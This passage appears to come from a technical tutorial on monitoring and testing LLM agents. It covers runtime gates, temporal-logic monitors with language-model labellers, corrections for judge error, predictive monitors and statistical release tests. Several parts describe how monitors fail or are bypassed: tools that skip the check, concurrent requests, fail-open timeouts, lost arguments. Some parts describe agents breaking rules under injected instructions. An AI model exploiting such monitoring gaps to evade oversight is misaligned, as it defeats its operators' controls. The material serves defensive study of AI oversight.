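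If a monitor uses only the reduced trace, it gives the same verdict to any two full traces that reduce to the same trace. If it is also always right, those two traces must have the same correct verdict. Conversely, if full traces with the same reduced trace always have the same correct verdict, a monitor can pick any full trace that produces the reduced trace it receives and return that full trace's correct verdict. The choice doesn't affect the verdict, so the monitor is always right. This proves that an exact rule exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it quickly.

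The STAC replay fails this condition for the rule that an approval and the destructive action after it must concern the same object. The program discards the arguments, so "approve A, delete A" and "approve A, delete B" both become an approval followed by a destructive action. No monitor that reads only those events can judge both correctly, whatever logic it uses.

Ferrando tested the same failure on an agent that needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about it. One monitor checked approvals, and another checked the content and destination of reports. With the full view, they blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. Without the incident numbers, they allowed a report about one incident based on approval for another. When the approval monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both safe requests.

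A monitor that blocks whenever the answer is unclear keeps the agent safe but stops legitimate work. The five general rules would do the same on AgentDojo because its traces contain no approvals, so the rules treat every risky action as unapproved.

Dropping events can also change what a rule means. If approval must have come within the last six events, removing irrelevant events from the trace makes an old approval look recent.

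### When a gate prevents harm

Even an exact monitor prevents nothing unless it can stop an action in time. Ferrando proves that no unsafe effect occurs if four conditions hold:

- Every effect passes through a gate.
- The gate handles one action at a time, so it always checks against what has actually happened.
- It rejects every action that would break the safety rule.
- A rejection, an error or a timeout stops the action.

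The proof shows that the history of completed effects is safe after every step. The history starts empty, so it is safe. If the gate blocks an action, the history doesn't change, and if it releases one, the third condition ensures that the history is still safe with that action added. The invariant in Hoare's division program is proved by the same kind of argument.

For the shop, each condition could fail in an ordinary way. The agent might have a second tool, for store credit, that bypasses the refund check. If the limit is €40, two €40 refunds might reach the gate together and both pass because the gate checks each against a total of zero. The rule might omit postage. The gate might allow payments when the policy service times out. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated a medical-evacuation agent and found that some tools could produce a forbidden effect without going through the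 relevant check (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*).

The gate also has to distinguish attempts from effects. If it treats a blocked refund as a permanent violation, it will reject every later refund, including valid ones. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection would fix that but could also erase the record of a genuine approval. Ferrando solves this by keeping the attempt in the audit log and judging the next request by what has taken effect.

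### What happens after a block

A recorded run can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. The agent might have corrected its mistake, tried another tool, asked the user or given up. ContrAgent's replay is therefore exact only up to the first block. After that, Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. This overcounts stopped attacks if the agent would have carried out the attack another way, and overcounts failed tasks if it would have recovered and finished the user's task.

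In the medical-evacuation simulation, a simple planner had to deliver a patient's record to a medical facility without breaking the rules on who may receive it. The planner broke the rules in 77% of 400 episodes without a gate and in none with one. The gate refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of those (80.5%), the planner went on to deliver the record within the rules. It gave up in the other 60 because no permitted facility was within reach.

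The delivery rate with the gate was 85%. If every blocked episode had counted as a failure, as in a replay, the rate would have been 23%.

This planner was a fixed program that read the reason for each refusal and tried the next option, so the 80.5% figure is weak evidence of how often a language model would recover. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues also ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 12 episodes in each condition. With injected instructions, it reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. The gate refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with injected instructions and 4.6 without them. Twelve episodes are too few for reliable rates, but they capture repeated refusals within an episode, which a replay that stops at the first block can't measure.

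## Using a language model to label events for a logical monitor

Ordinary code can compare refund amounts and order numbers, but a shop's policy may also contain terms such as "greet the customer warmly" and "don't give medical advice". ContrAgent's deterministic predicates can't reliably recognise these, because an agent can give medical advice in countless wordings. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), in which a language model labels each event with the propositions that are true of it. A logical procedure then works out whether the sequence of labels breaks a rule, so the model doesn't have to judge the whole transcript against the policy. *FormalJudge* (2026) divides the work similarly. A model answers yes-or-no questions about a trace, and a program in Dafny, a language with built-in verification,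 combines the answers.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

TRAC uses a technique called formula progression. After each event, it rewrites the rule into a new formula that the rest of the session must satisfy. One of Alamdari and colleagues' examples is that the agent must not ship a product until payment is confirmed, or ¬ship U paid. To progress this formula, TRAC expands it into

paid now, or (no shipment now, and ¬ship U paid from the next event on).

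It then replaces each "now" part with true or false, according to the labels, and simplifies.

| Event | Label | Expanded formula | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about delivery | None | False or (true and ¬ship U paid) | ¬ship U paid |
| The agent writes that payment is pending | None | False or (true and ¬ship U paid) | ¬ship U paid |
| The bank confirms payment | paid | True or (true and ¬ship U paid) | True |
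| The agent ships the order | ship | True | True |

If the agent had shipped at the second event, the formula would have become "false or (false and ¬ship U paid)", which simplifies to false. TRAC reports a violation when the formula becomes false and satisfaction when it becomes true. Otherwise the verdict is undecided, as it would be if nobody ever paid for the order.

Other rules create duties that must be met later. For example, G(paid → F ship) requires every paid order to eventually ship. Once payment arrives, the formula becomes F ship ∧ G(paid → F ship), where F ship is the outstanding duty. A program can translate F ship into English and add it to the agent's prompt. TRAC also saves the events that changed the formula as evidence for its verdict.

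Like ContrAgent, which also rewrites formulas, TRAC can report a violation late. Suppose the bank flags the paid order as fraudulent, and another rule forbids shipping after a fraud warning. The remaining formula now includes both F ship (the order eventually ships) and G ¬ship (it never ships). No session can satisfy both, but a program that simplifies them separately stays undecided until the agent ships. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by checking after each event whether any continuation could satisfy the remaining formula. This method handled 18% more test cases than building a full automaton in advance, which often timed out on large formulas. When both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast.

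### TRAC against judges that read the whole log

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged complete logs. The logs came from several models acting as agents in three simulated environments. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them.

| Environment | Agent's task | Rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 3 before package 2 |
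| TextWorld | Cook a meal in a text game | 4 | Examine an item in the step after taking it |
| ScienceWorld | Measure temperatures in a simulated laboratory | 5 | Go through a door in the step after opening it |

One group of judges received only the log and the rules in English. A second group also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third received those examples plus the correct labels for every step. Each method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, was an average over 40 runs.

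TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was probably with order and timing rather than recognising single events.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on labels that ordinary code had extracted from the simulators. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, whereas a judge also lost points if it read an English rule differently from the formula. The judges also had to name the exact step of each violation. For example, one TextWorld rule forbids taking the knife unless the agent uses it within four steps, so a judge that reported a violation at step three was wrong. The prompt asked for a verdict on each action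 but not for any working.

Six of the models were also tested as labellers, with these accuracies:

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which is hard to reconcile with the first column. All six models scored between 77% and 79% in IPC-Trucks, so a stronger model would probably not help. A likely reason is that the labelling prompt asks about a single action, while some of the truck rules depend on which storage areas earlier actions have filled. The high figures elsewhere may also overstate how well the labellers work. If most propositions are false at most steps, a labeller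 that rarely outputs "true" will be accurate overall and still miss many of the events that matter.

### How judges fail as logs grow

A second set of experiments tested reasoning about time separately from labelling. Each step of an artificial log described an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, so labelling was trivial. A simple rule required one event and then another at some later step. A complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

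| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from about 10 steps and fell almost to 50%; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined; smaller ones fell to about 50% |
| Number of rules to check, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined notably | The strongest models declined too |
| Number of things described in each step | Smaller models declined; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too |

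Rewriting the rule in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, didn't reliably help.

These experiments don't fully separate the effects of distance, log length and number of rules. The logs became longer as the distance between events increased, so length alone might explain the first decline. With the complex rule, the distance also changed with the number of rules, from about 23 steps for one rule to 117 for five and 40 for twenty.

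The newest model in the study is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Later models have probably narrowed the gap on simple rules, which the strongest models in the study already handled well, but long logs with complicated rules may still be difficult. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on long proofs with parts hidden and found that the main difficulty had become keeping track of a consistent state over hundreds of steps. By the strictest measure, GPT-5.4 did half as well as GPT-5.2, though on just 50 problems. This evidence is indirect because filling in a proof differs from auditing a log, and both models are now several versions old. A newer model could also avoid the problem by writing a small program to check the order of events, in effect building its own version of TRAC.

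### What a wrong label does to the verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that if it reports a violation, no continuation of the session can satisfy the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. But the theorem assumes that the labeller never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one. It also does not establish that the formula matches the English rule.

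Small error rates add up over a session. If a labeller makes a mistake on 1% of events, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in 100 events is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

In practice, a labeller's mistakes tend to cluster. A labeller that mislabels "your payment is processing" as a confirmation will probably do so every time the phrase appears. At the same overall error rate, clustered mistakes occur in fewer sessions, but those sessions contain more of them.

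Whether a labeling mistake changes the verdict depends on the formula. If the rule is that the agent must never give medical advice, one false "advice" label anywhere in the session produces a violation. If 1% of harmless events get that label, TRAC will wrongly flag 63% of compliant 100-event sessions. It will rarely miss a real violation, because the language model would have to mislabel the event where the agent gives advice.

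The rule that the agent must greet the customer warmly at some point fails in the opposite way. A single false "greeting" label satisfies it permanently, so at the same labeling error rate, 63% of 100-event sessions without a greeting would pass. If the rule required the greeting in the agent's first message, only one label would matter, and the monitor's error rate would be 1%.

For ¬ship U paid, mistakes after a correctly labelled payment have no effect, because the formula is already true. A false "paid" label before the payment also makes the formula permanently true, so the monitor will miss the violation if the unpaid order later ships. If the agent ships an unpaid order at event 51 and each earlier event has a 1% chance of a false "paid" label, TRAC will miss the violation about 40% of the time. The shop should therefore get "paid" from its payment system and use a language model only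 for propositions that depend on wording.

A variant of TRAC resets the formula after each verdict, so one false alarm doesn't hide every later violation and the developer can count violations. The reset doesn't remove the false alarm itself.

### Correcting a measured violation rate

A developer who can't prevent mistakes can still correct for them when estimating how often an agent breaks a rule. The correction treats the labeller and the formula together as one judge, which flags or passes each session. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a session with a violation. Its specificity c is the probability that it passes a compliant one. If v is the true violation rate, the expected share of flagged sessions is

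p = s × v + (1 − c) × (1 − v).

Solving for v gives

v = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

Suppose the judge flags 140 of 1,000 sessions, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The corrected violation rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. At that rate, 50 sessions contain a violation, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 compliant sessions, which brings the total to 140. The uncorrected rate of 14% is nearly three times the corrected rate.

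In practice, the developer has to estimate s and c from sessions that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If people had labelled 100 sessions with violations and 100 without, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give the 5% estimate a 95% margin of about 7.5 percentage points (a later section explains confidence intervals). The true rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 12%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most sessions are compliant. With 1,000 labelled compliant sessions instead of 100, the margin would shrink to about 3.5 points.

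The correction fails when s + c = 1, because the judge then flags compliant and non-compliant sessions equally often. When s + c is only slightly above 1, the denominator is small and magnifies every error in the estimates. The formula can also return a negative rate. If the judge in the example had flagged only 8% of sessions, the result would be −2.5%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero.

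A harder failure to notice occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the labelled sessions and the ones under study. With a "never" rule and a 1% chance of a false label per event, specificity is about 90% for ten-event sessions but only 82% for twenty-event sessions. Suppose the developer measured specificity on ten-event sessions, and sessions then doubled in length. With a true violation rate of 5% and the same sensitivity, the judge would now flag about 22% of sessions. Correcting with the old specificity would give an estimated violation rate of 15%, so the agent would appear to have become three times worse even though it had not changed.

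Comparing two agents carries the same risk. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges grading two models' answers to exam questions. For biology, one judge's value of s + c − 1 was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison that used the same correction for both models, the estimate confidently favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before deciding whether the models can share a correction. This requires more human labelling, so the automatic judge saves less work.

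The correction also applies only to rates. It can't identify which of the 140 flagged sessions are the 95 false alarms, so it doesn't help a monitor decide whether to block an action.

### Predicting violations by sampling

All the monitors described so far evaluate an event only after it occurs. A predictive monitor instead estimates the probability of a future violation, so that a program can intervene early.

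TRAC's predictive version does this by sampling. Before each action, it has the model generate several possible continuations of the session, labels them, and progresses the formula through each one. If the agent ships before payment in four out of ten continuations, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead and tested three interventions:

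- Resampling generates five possible actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Injection adds the rule at risk to the agent's prompt, in English, and tells the agent to double-check it.
- Switching takes the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test to pass, since one of three interventions may reduce the rate by chance. The experiments also deliberately left out models so capable that violations would be rare, and those models have less to gain.

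The sampled continuations contain no new input from outside. This suits an agent carrying out a plan, but a support agent's next action often depends on what the customer writes or what a tool returns. A monitor using continuations in which the customer never replies may predict the wrong violations.

### Predicting violations from past runs

ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, learns the risk from past runs instead. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

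1. A developer picks the facts that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of these facts is a state.
2. The system records the agent's runs and counts how often each state follows another. In the example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%.
3. These frequencies form a Markov chain, like the one for TaxiNet. The system adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition it has never observed doesn't get a probability of zero. The published TaxiNet model had no such safeguard.
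4. PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. During a run, ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

A small invented chain shows the calculation. While the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, there is a 60% chance at each step that nothing changes, a 30% chance that it turns the stove off and finishes safely, and a 10% chance that it leaves. Once outside, it returns in time or stays away too long, with equal probability. Let u be the risk in the kitchen and w the risk outside. Then

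u = 0.6u + 0.1w and w = 0.5 + 0.5u,

so u is 14% and w is 57%. The probability of staying safe is 86% in the kitchen and 43% outside. With θ at 0.7, ProbGuard would intervene when the agent left. With θ at 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the agent turned on the stove.

### What early intervention costs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider.

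| Response to predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting removed 94% of unsafe runs but lost more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. Warning the agent was a better tradeoff, cutting unsafe runs by about two-thirds while keeping 80% of completions. It was also safer and more productive than stopping at θ = 0.5. A warned agent still ended up in an unsafe state in one out of seven runs, so warnings alone would be a poor safeguard for actions that can't be undone.

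The same trade-off appeared in simulated driving, where the monitored system was conventional driving software, not a language model. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At θ = 0.7, it gave its longest warning, 38.7 seconds, but also flagged every safe drive.

A theorem bounds the error in ProbGuard's predicted probabilities, given enough runs. The experiments used only 30 runs per task, while the bound would have required between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent, so only the measurements support that agent's results. The theorem also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. An agent that has already ignored two warnings may be more likely to ignore a third, but if the states don't record warnings, the chain gives it the same risk as before. A chain learned from one model's runs may also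 be wrong after the developer switches to another model.

Sampling needs no earlier runs and uses the whole history, but it requires several extra model calls at every step. ProbGuard can calculate its probabilities in advance and look them up in under 50 milliseconds. Neither would replace the shop's refund gate, because at the moment of payment the gate can check the refund limit exactly. Prediction is more useful for duties that become hard to meet if the agent waits too long, such as answering a complaint before a deadline.

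## Deciding from repeated runs whether an agent is good enough to release

A monitor can show that one session broke a rule, but before release the shop has to know how often its support agent keeps the contract. Suppose the contract requires a correct refund in at least 85% of cases. A single trace can't show whether the agent meets that requirement, because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time can produce the same successful session as one that succeeds 99% of the time. One success shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%, since an agent with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing that success.

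*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that runs an agent repeatedly on a test scenario and returns one of three verdicts. A pass allows release, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person, who can order more runs.

### How many clean runs are enough

The simplest acceptance criterion allows no failures at all. Suppose the shop wants to show that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, the probability of n independent runs without a failure would be at most 0.99^n. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

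0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The shop therefore needs 299 clean runs. For a small failure limit ε, the number of clean runs needed is roughly 3/ε, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good. If a team submits mostly bad agents, many of those that pass may still be bad.

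The rule can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 runs but cuts that agent's risk of rejection to 8%. The team has to choose between the two rules before it sees any results.

### One interval, three verdicts

A threshold such as 85% allows some failures, so the developer calculates a confidence interval for the pass rate from k passes in n runs. AgentAssay passes the agent if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails it if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

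The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the pass rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation. With p̂ = k/n, it contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Solving for p gives the two ends:

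(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here are three results for a threshold of 85%.

| Passes | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 56.2% to 80.9% | 55.4% to 82.1% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.06% to 93.4% | 84.98% to 93.8% | Pass with Wilson, inconclusive with Clopper–Pearson |

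The last two rows have the same observed rate, 90%, but different numbers of runs. The last row is also Bhardwaj's example of a pass, though whether it passes depends on which interval the developer uses. AgentAssay uses Wilson for its verdicts, but the proof that it controls errors uses Clopper–Pearson. The difference does little harm here, because an agent just below 85% would get 180 or more passes in only about 2.5% of such tests. But a team that chose its interval after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the verdict it wanted.

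Good agents often get an inconclusive verdict. If the agent's true rate were 90%, it would pass a 200-run test only slightly more than half the time. The shop would need about 470 runs to give it a 90% chance of passing.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Each run of an agent costs money, and fixing the number of runs in advance wastes money when the first few already show that the agent is bad. With the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, testers decide after every run whether to stop. AgentAssay uses it to compare two hypotheses, for example that the pass rate is 90% and that it has fallen to 80%.

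The test keeps a ratio of how probable the results would be at 80% to how probable they would be at 90%. The ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. Let α be the accepted chance of failing a 90% agent and β the accepted chance of passing an 80% agent. The two stopping thresholds are

fail when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and pass when it falls to β/(1 − α).

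With α at 5% and β at 10%, these are 18 and about 0.105. The following agent fails after seven runs.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Failure | Failure | Pass | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 12.6 | 25.3 |

An agent that never failed would pass after 20 runs. At a true success rate of 90% or 80%, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% case, which doesn't match the formula. Agents between the two rates take longest, averaging about 80 runs at 85%.

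Developers usually cap the number of runs, which makes an inconclusive verdict possible again. With these settings and a cap of 30 runs, an agent with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass only 27% of the time, and most of the other tests would be inconclusive.

### Checking results as they arrive

A team can check the SPRT after every run because its thresholds allow for repeated checks, but a fixed-size test doesn't have this protection. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, which gives it a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. If the team starts again after each unsuccessful attempt, the agent's chance of passing within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

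Repeatedly checking the same growing set of results raises the chance of an error less than checking separate sets would, because each check shares most of its data with the previous one. But if the team recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate still rises from 5% to about 19%. With unlimited checks, it approaches 100%.

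Anytime-valid tests stay within their error limit no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop testing. Many of these tests use e-values. As *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains, an e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true, so it is rarely large by chance. Multiplying the e-values from successive runs gives a running measure of the evidence.

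It helps to think of this as a bet. The shop wants to reject the hypothesis that the agent's pass rate is 85% or lower, so it bets an imaginary €1 against it. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third. If the true rate is exactly 85%, the expected multiplier is

0.85 × (0.95/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.05/0.15) = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

At lower rates it is less than 1. So if the hypothesis is true, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches €20 is at most one in 20. This limit comes from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) names as the basis of these tests. The shop can stop testing and pass the agent as soon as the stake reaches €20, which takes 27 runs if the agent never fails.

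The drawback is that a poorly chosen bet wastes evidence. These multipliers suit an agent that passes 95% of the time. If the agent passes 90%, which is also good enough, the stake would tend to shrink, and a more cautious bet would work better. The shop may change its bet between runs, as long as it sets each bet before seeing that run's result.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies such a test to groups of agents and shows that the SPRT is a special case that uses the best possible bet. The test's measured false positive rate never exceeded 4.71%. Runs can depend on each other, as long as the next run's expected result is no better than the hypothesis allows when the hypothesis is true, whatever the earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property to let testers choose each new test based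 on earlier failures, which is how people usually look for weaknesses.

### Comparing two versions

After the shop changes the agent's instructions, it wants to know whether the new version is worse. Suppose the old version passes nine runs out of ten and the new version passes seven. Fisher's exact test, which AgentAssay can use here, starts from the totals of 16 passes and 4 failures. If the two versions were equally good, the new version would have three or more of the four failures 29% of the time, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 90 and 70 passes out of 100, the probability of the new version doing at least that much worse by chance would be below 0.1%.

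AgentAssay reports a regression only if this probability is below α and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest drop that matters to the developer. According to Bhardwaj's formula, a team needs about 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

That formula covers only the first condition. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, and the tool will then report no regression, however many runs the team does. The detection rate in this case is therefore about 50%, rather than the 90% stated in the paper's theorem. A team that needs to detect ten-point drops should set δ well below ten points.

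### Many clauses at once

A real contract has many clauses, and testing each one separately makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent clauses and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an unchanged agent has a 64% chance of triggering at least one.

AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed.) With m clauses, the smallest p-value must be at most α/m for its clause to count as a regression, the next at most α/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose three clauses have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. All three would count as regressions at the 5% level without a correction, but only the first does with it, because 0.01 is below 0.05/3 (about 0.0167) and 0.03 is above 0.05/2 (0.025). The procedure stops at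 the second clause, so it doesn't test the third.

If the agent is released only when every clause passes, adding clauses makes it more likely that a good agent is rejected. A good agent with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent clauses has only a 12% chance of passing them all. More clauses therefore require more runs per clause to keep the same chance of releasing a good agent. Adding clauses doesn't make a wrong release more likely, since the clause that the agent breaks would still have to pass by mistake.

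Averaging the clauses would avoid these corrections but hide what changed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 benchmark questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under Fisher's test. Their correction for multiple tests, which is looser than Holm's, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times as a check, the procedure flagged nothing.

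The average score rose on all three benchmarks from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions. A shop whose refund cases resembled those questions would have been worse off after upgrading, despite the higher averages. Even with 50 runs per question, the results were inconclusive for 8% to 25% of the questions in each comparison.

The size of the drop also depended on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that allowed small differences in format. The drop could cause problems in a program that needs an exact format, but would hardly affect a human reader.

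### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj ran five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks. The 7,605 trials cost $227. The main experiment compared several ways of checking for a regression.

| Method | Average new runs per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 0% |
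| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system with stored traces | 0 | 94% |

A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that summarise a trace, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs.

The sequential test saved 78% of the runs by stopping after 22 instead of 100. It stopped at the same point every time because every agent passed every run, so the saving is what one would expect for an agent that never fails. For an agent whose true pass rate is at the threshold, the test would save only about half the runs. The tasks were also short, averaging 112 tokens (pieces of words) per trial for GPT-5.2, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work through dozens of steps.

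The comparison of 86% with 0% is weak evidence for the fingerprint test, because Bhardwaj had not introduced any regression. The pass rates stayed at 100%, so the methods based on them correctly found nothing. The fingerprint test raised alarms, but without a known change, nobody can tell how many were detections and how many were false. A convincing experiment would plant faults in some versions, leave others unchanged, and count the alarms in both groups. Bhardwaj is preparing experiments with planted regressions.

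Fingerprints may still be a useful early warning. If the support agent began looking up every order five times, its costs could rise while its refunds all stayed correct, and the pass rate wouldn't reveal the problem. A changed fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the agent has broken its contract.

The full system needed no new runs because it analysed stored traces. This works for checking an old agent against a new rule. For example, the shop could write a clause today and count how often last month's agent broke it. But if the shop switches models, the stored traces still contain the old model's actions, and the new model might have called a different tool at the first step. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in a theorem stating that regression tests need fresh runs of the new version. Stored traces can replace only the old version's runs, so they reduce the runs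 needed for a real regression test by at most half, not 100%.

### Many runs on few inputs

All these calculations assume that the scoring is correct, or that the team has corrected for a judge's errors as in the previous section. The fixed-size tests and the SPRT also assume independent runs. Bhardwaj warns that a provider may reuse a stored answer for an identical request, or update the model during a test.

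The choice of inputs can distort the result more than either. An AgentAssay scenario has a single input, so a pass verdict covers only that input. Suppose the support agent always mishandles 5% of refund cases and handles the rest perfectly. If the shop picks ten cases at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 60% chance that all 300 runs will be clean. The shop would then conclude from the 299-run rule that the failure rate is below 1%, when it is really 5%. With 300 different cases run once each, the chance of a clean result would be about one in five million.

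Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two kinds of variation with a formula. For N inputs and R runs on each,

variance of the average score = (B + W/R)/N,

where B is the variance in pass rate between inputs and W is the average variance between runs on the same input. Extra runs reduce only the W term, while extra inputs reduce both.

One study ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74 for the median model, so its 495 runs per prompt gave about as much information as 124 independent runs. An interval that treated the runs as independent was half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Compared with running each problem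 once, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by just 14% for the median model. The models used a low-randomness setting, and repetition would help more at a higher one.

Repetition is more useful for comparing two versions on the same inputs, because much of the variation in difficulty between inputs cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, their scores must differ by at least about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

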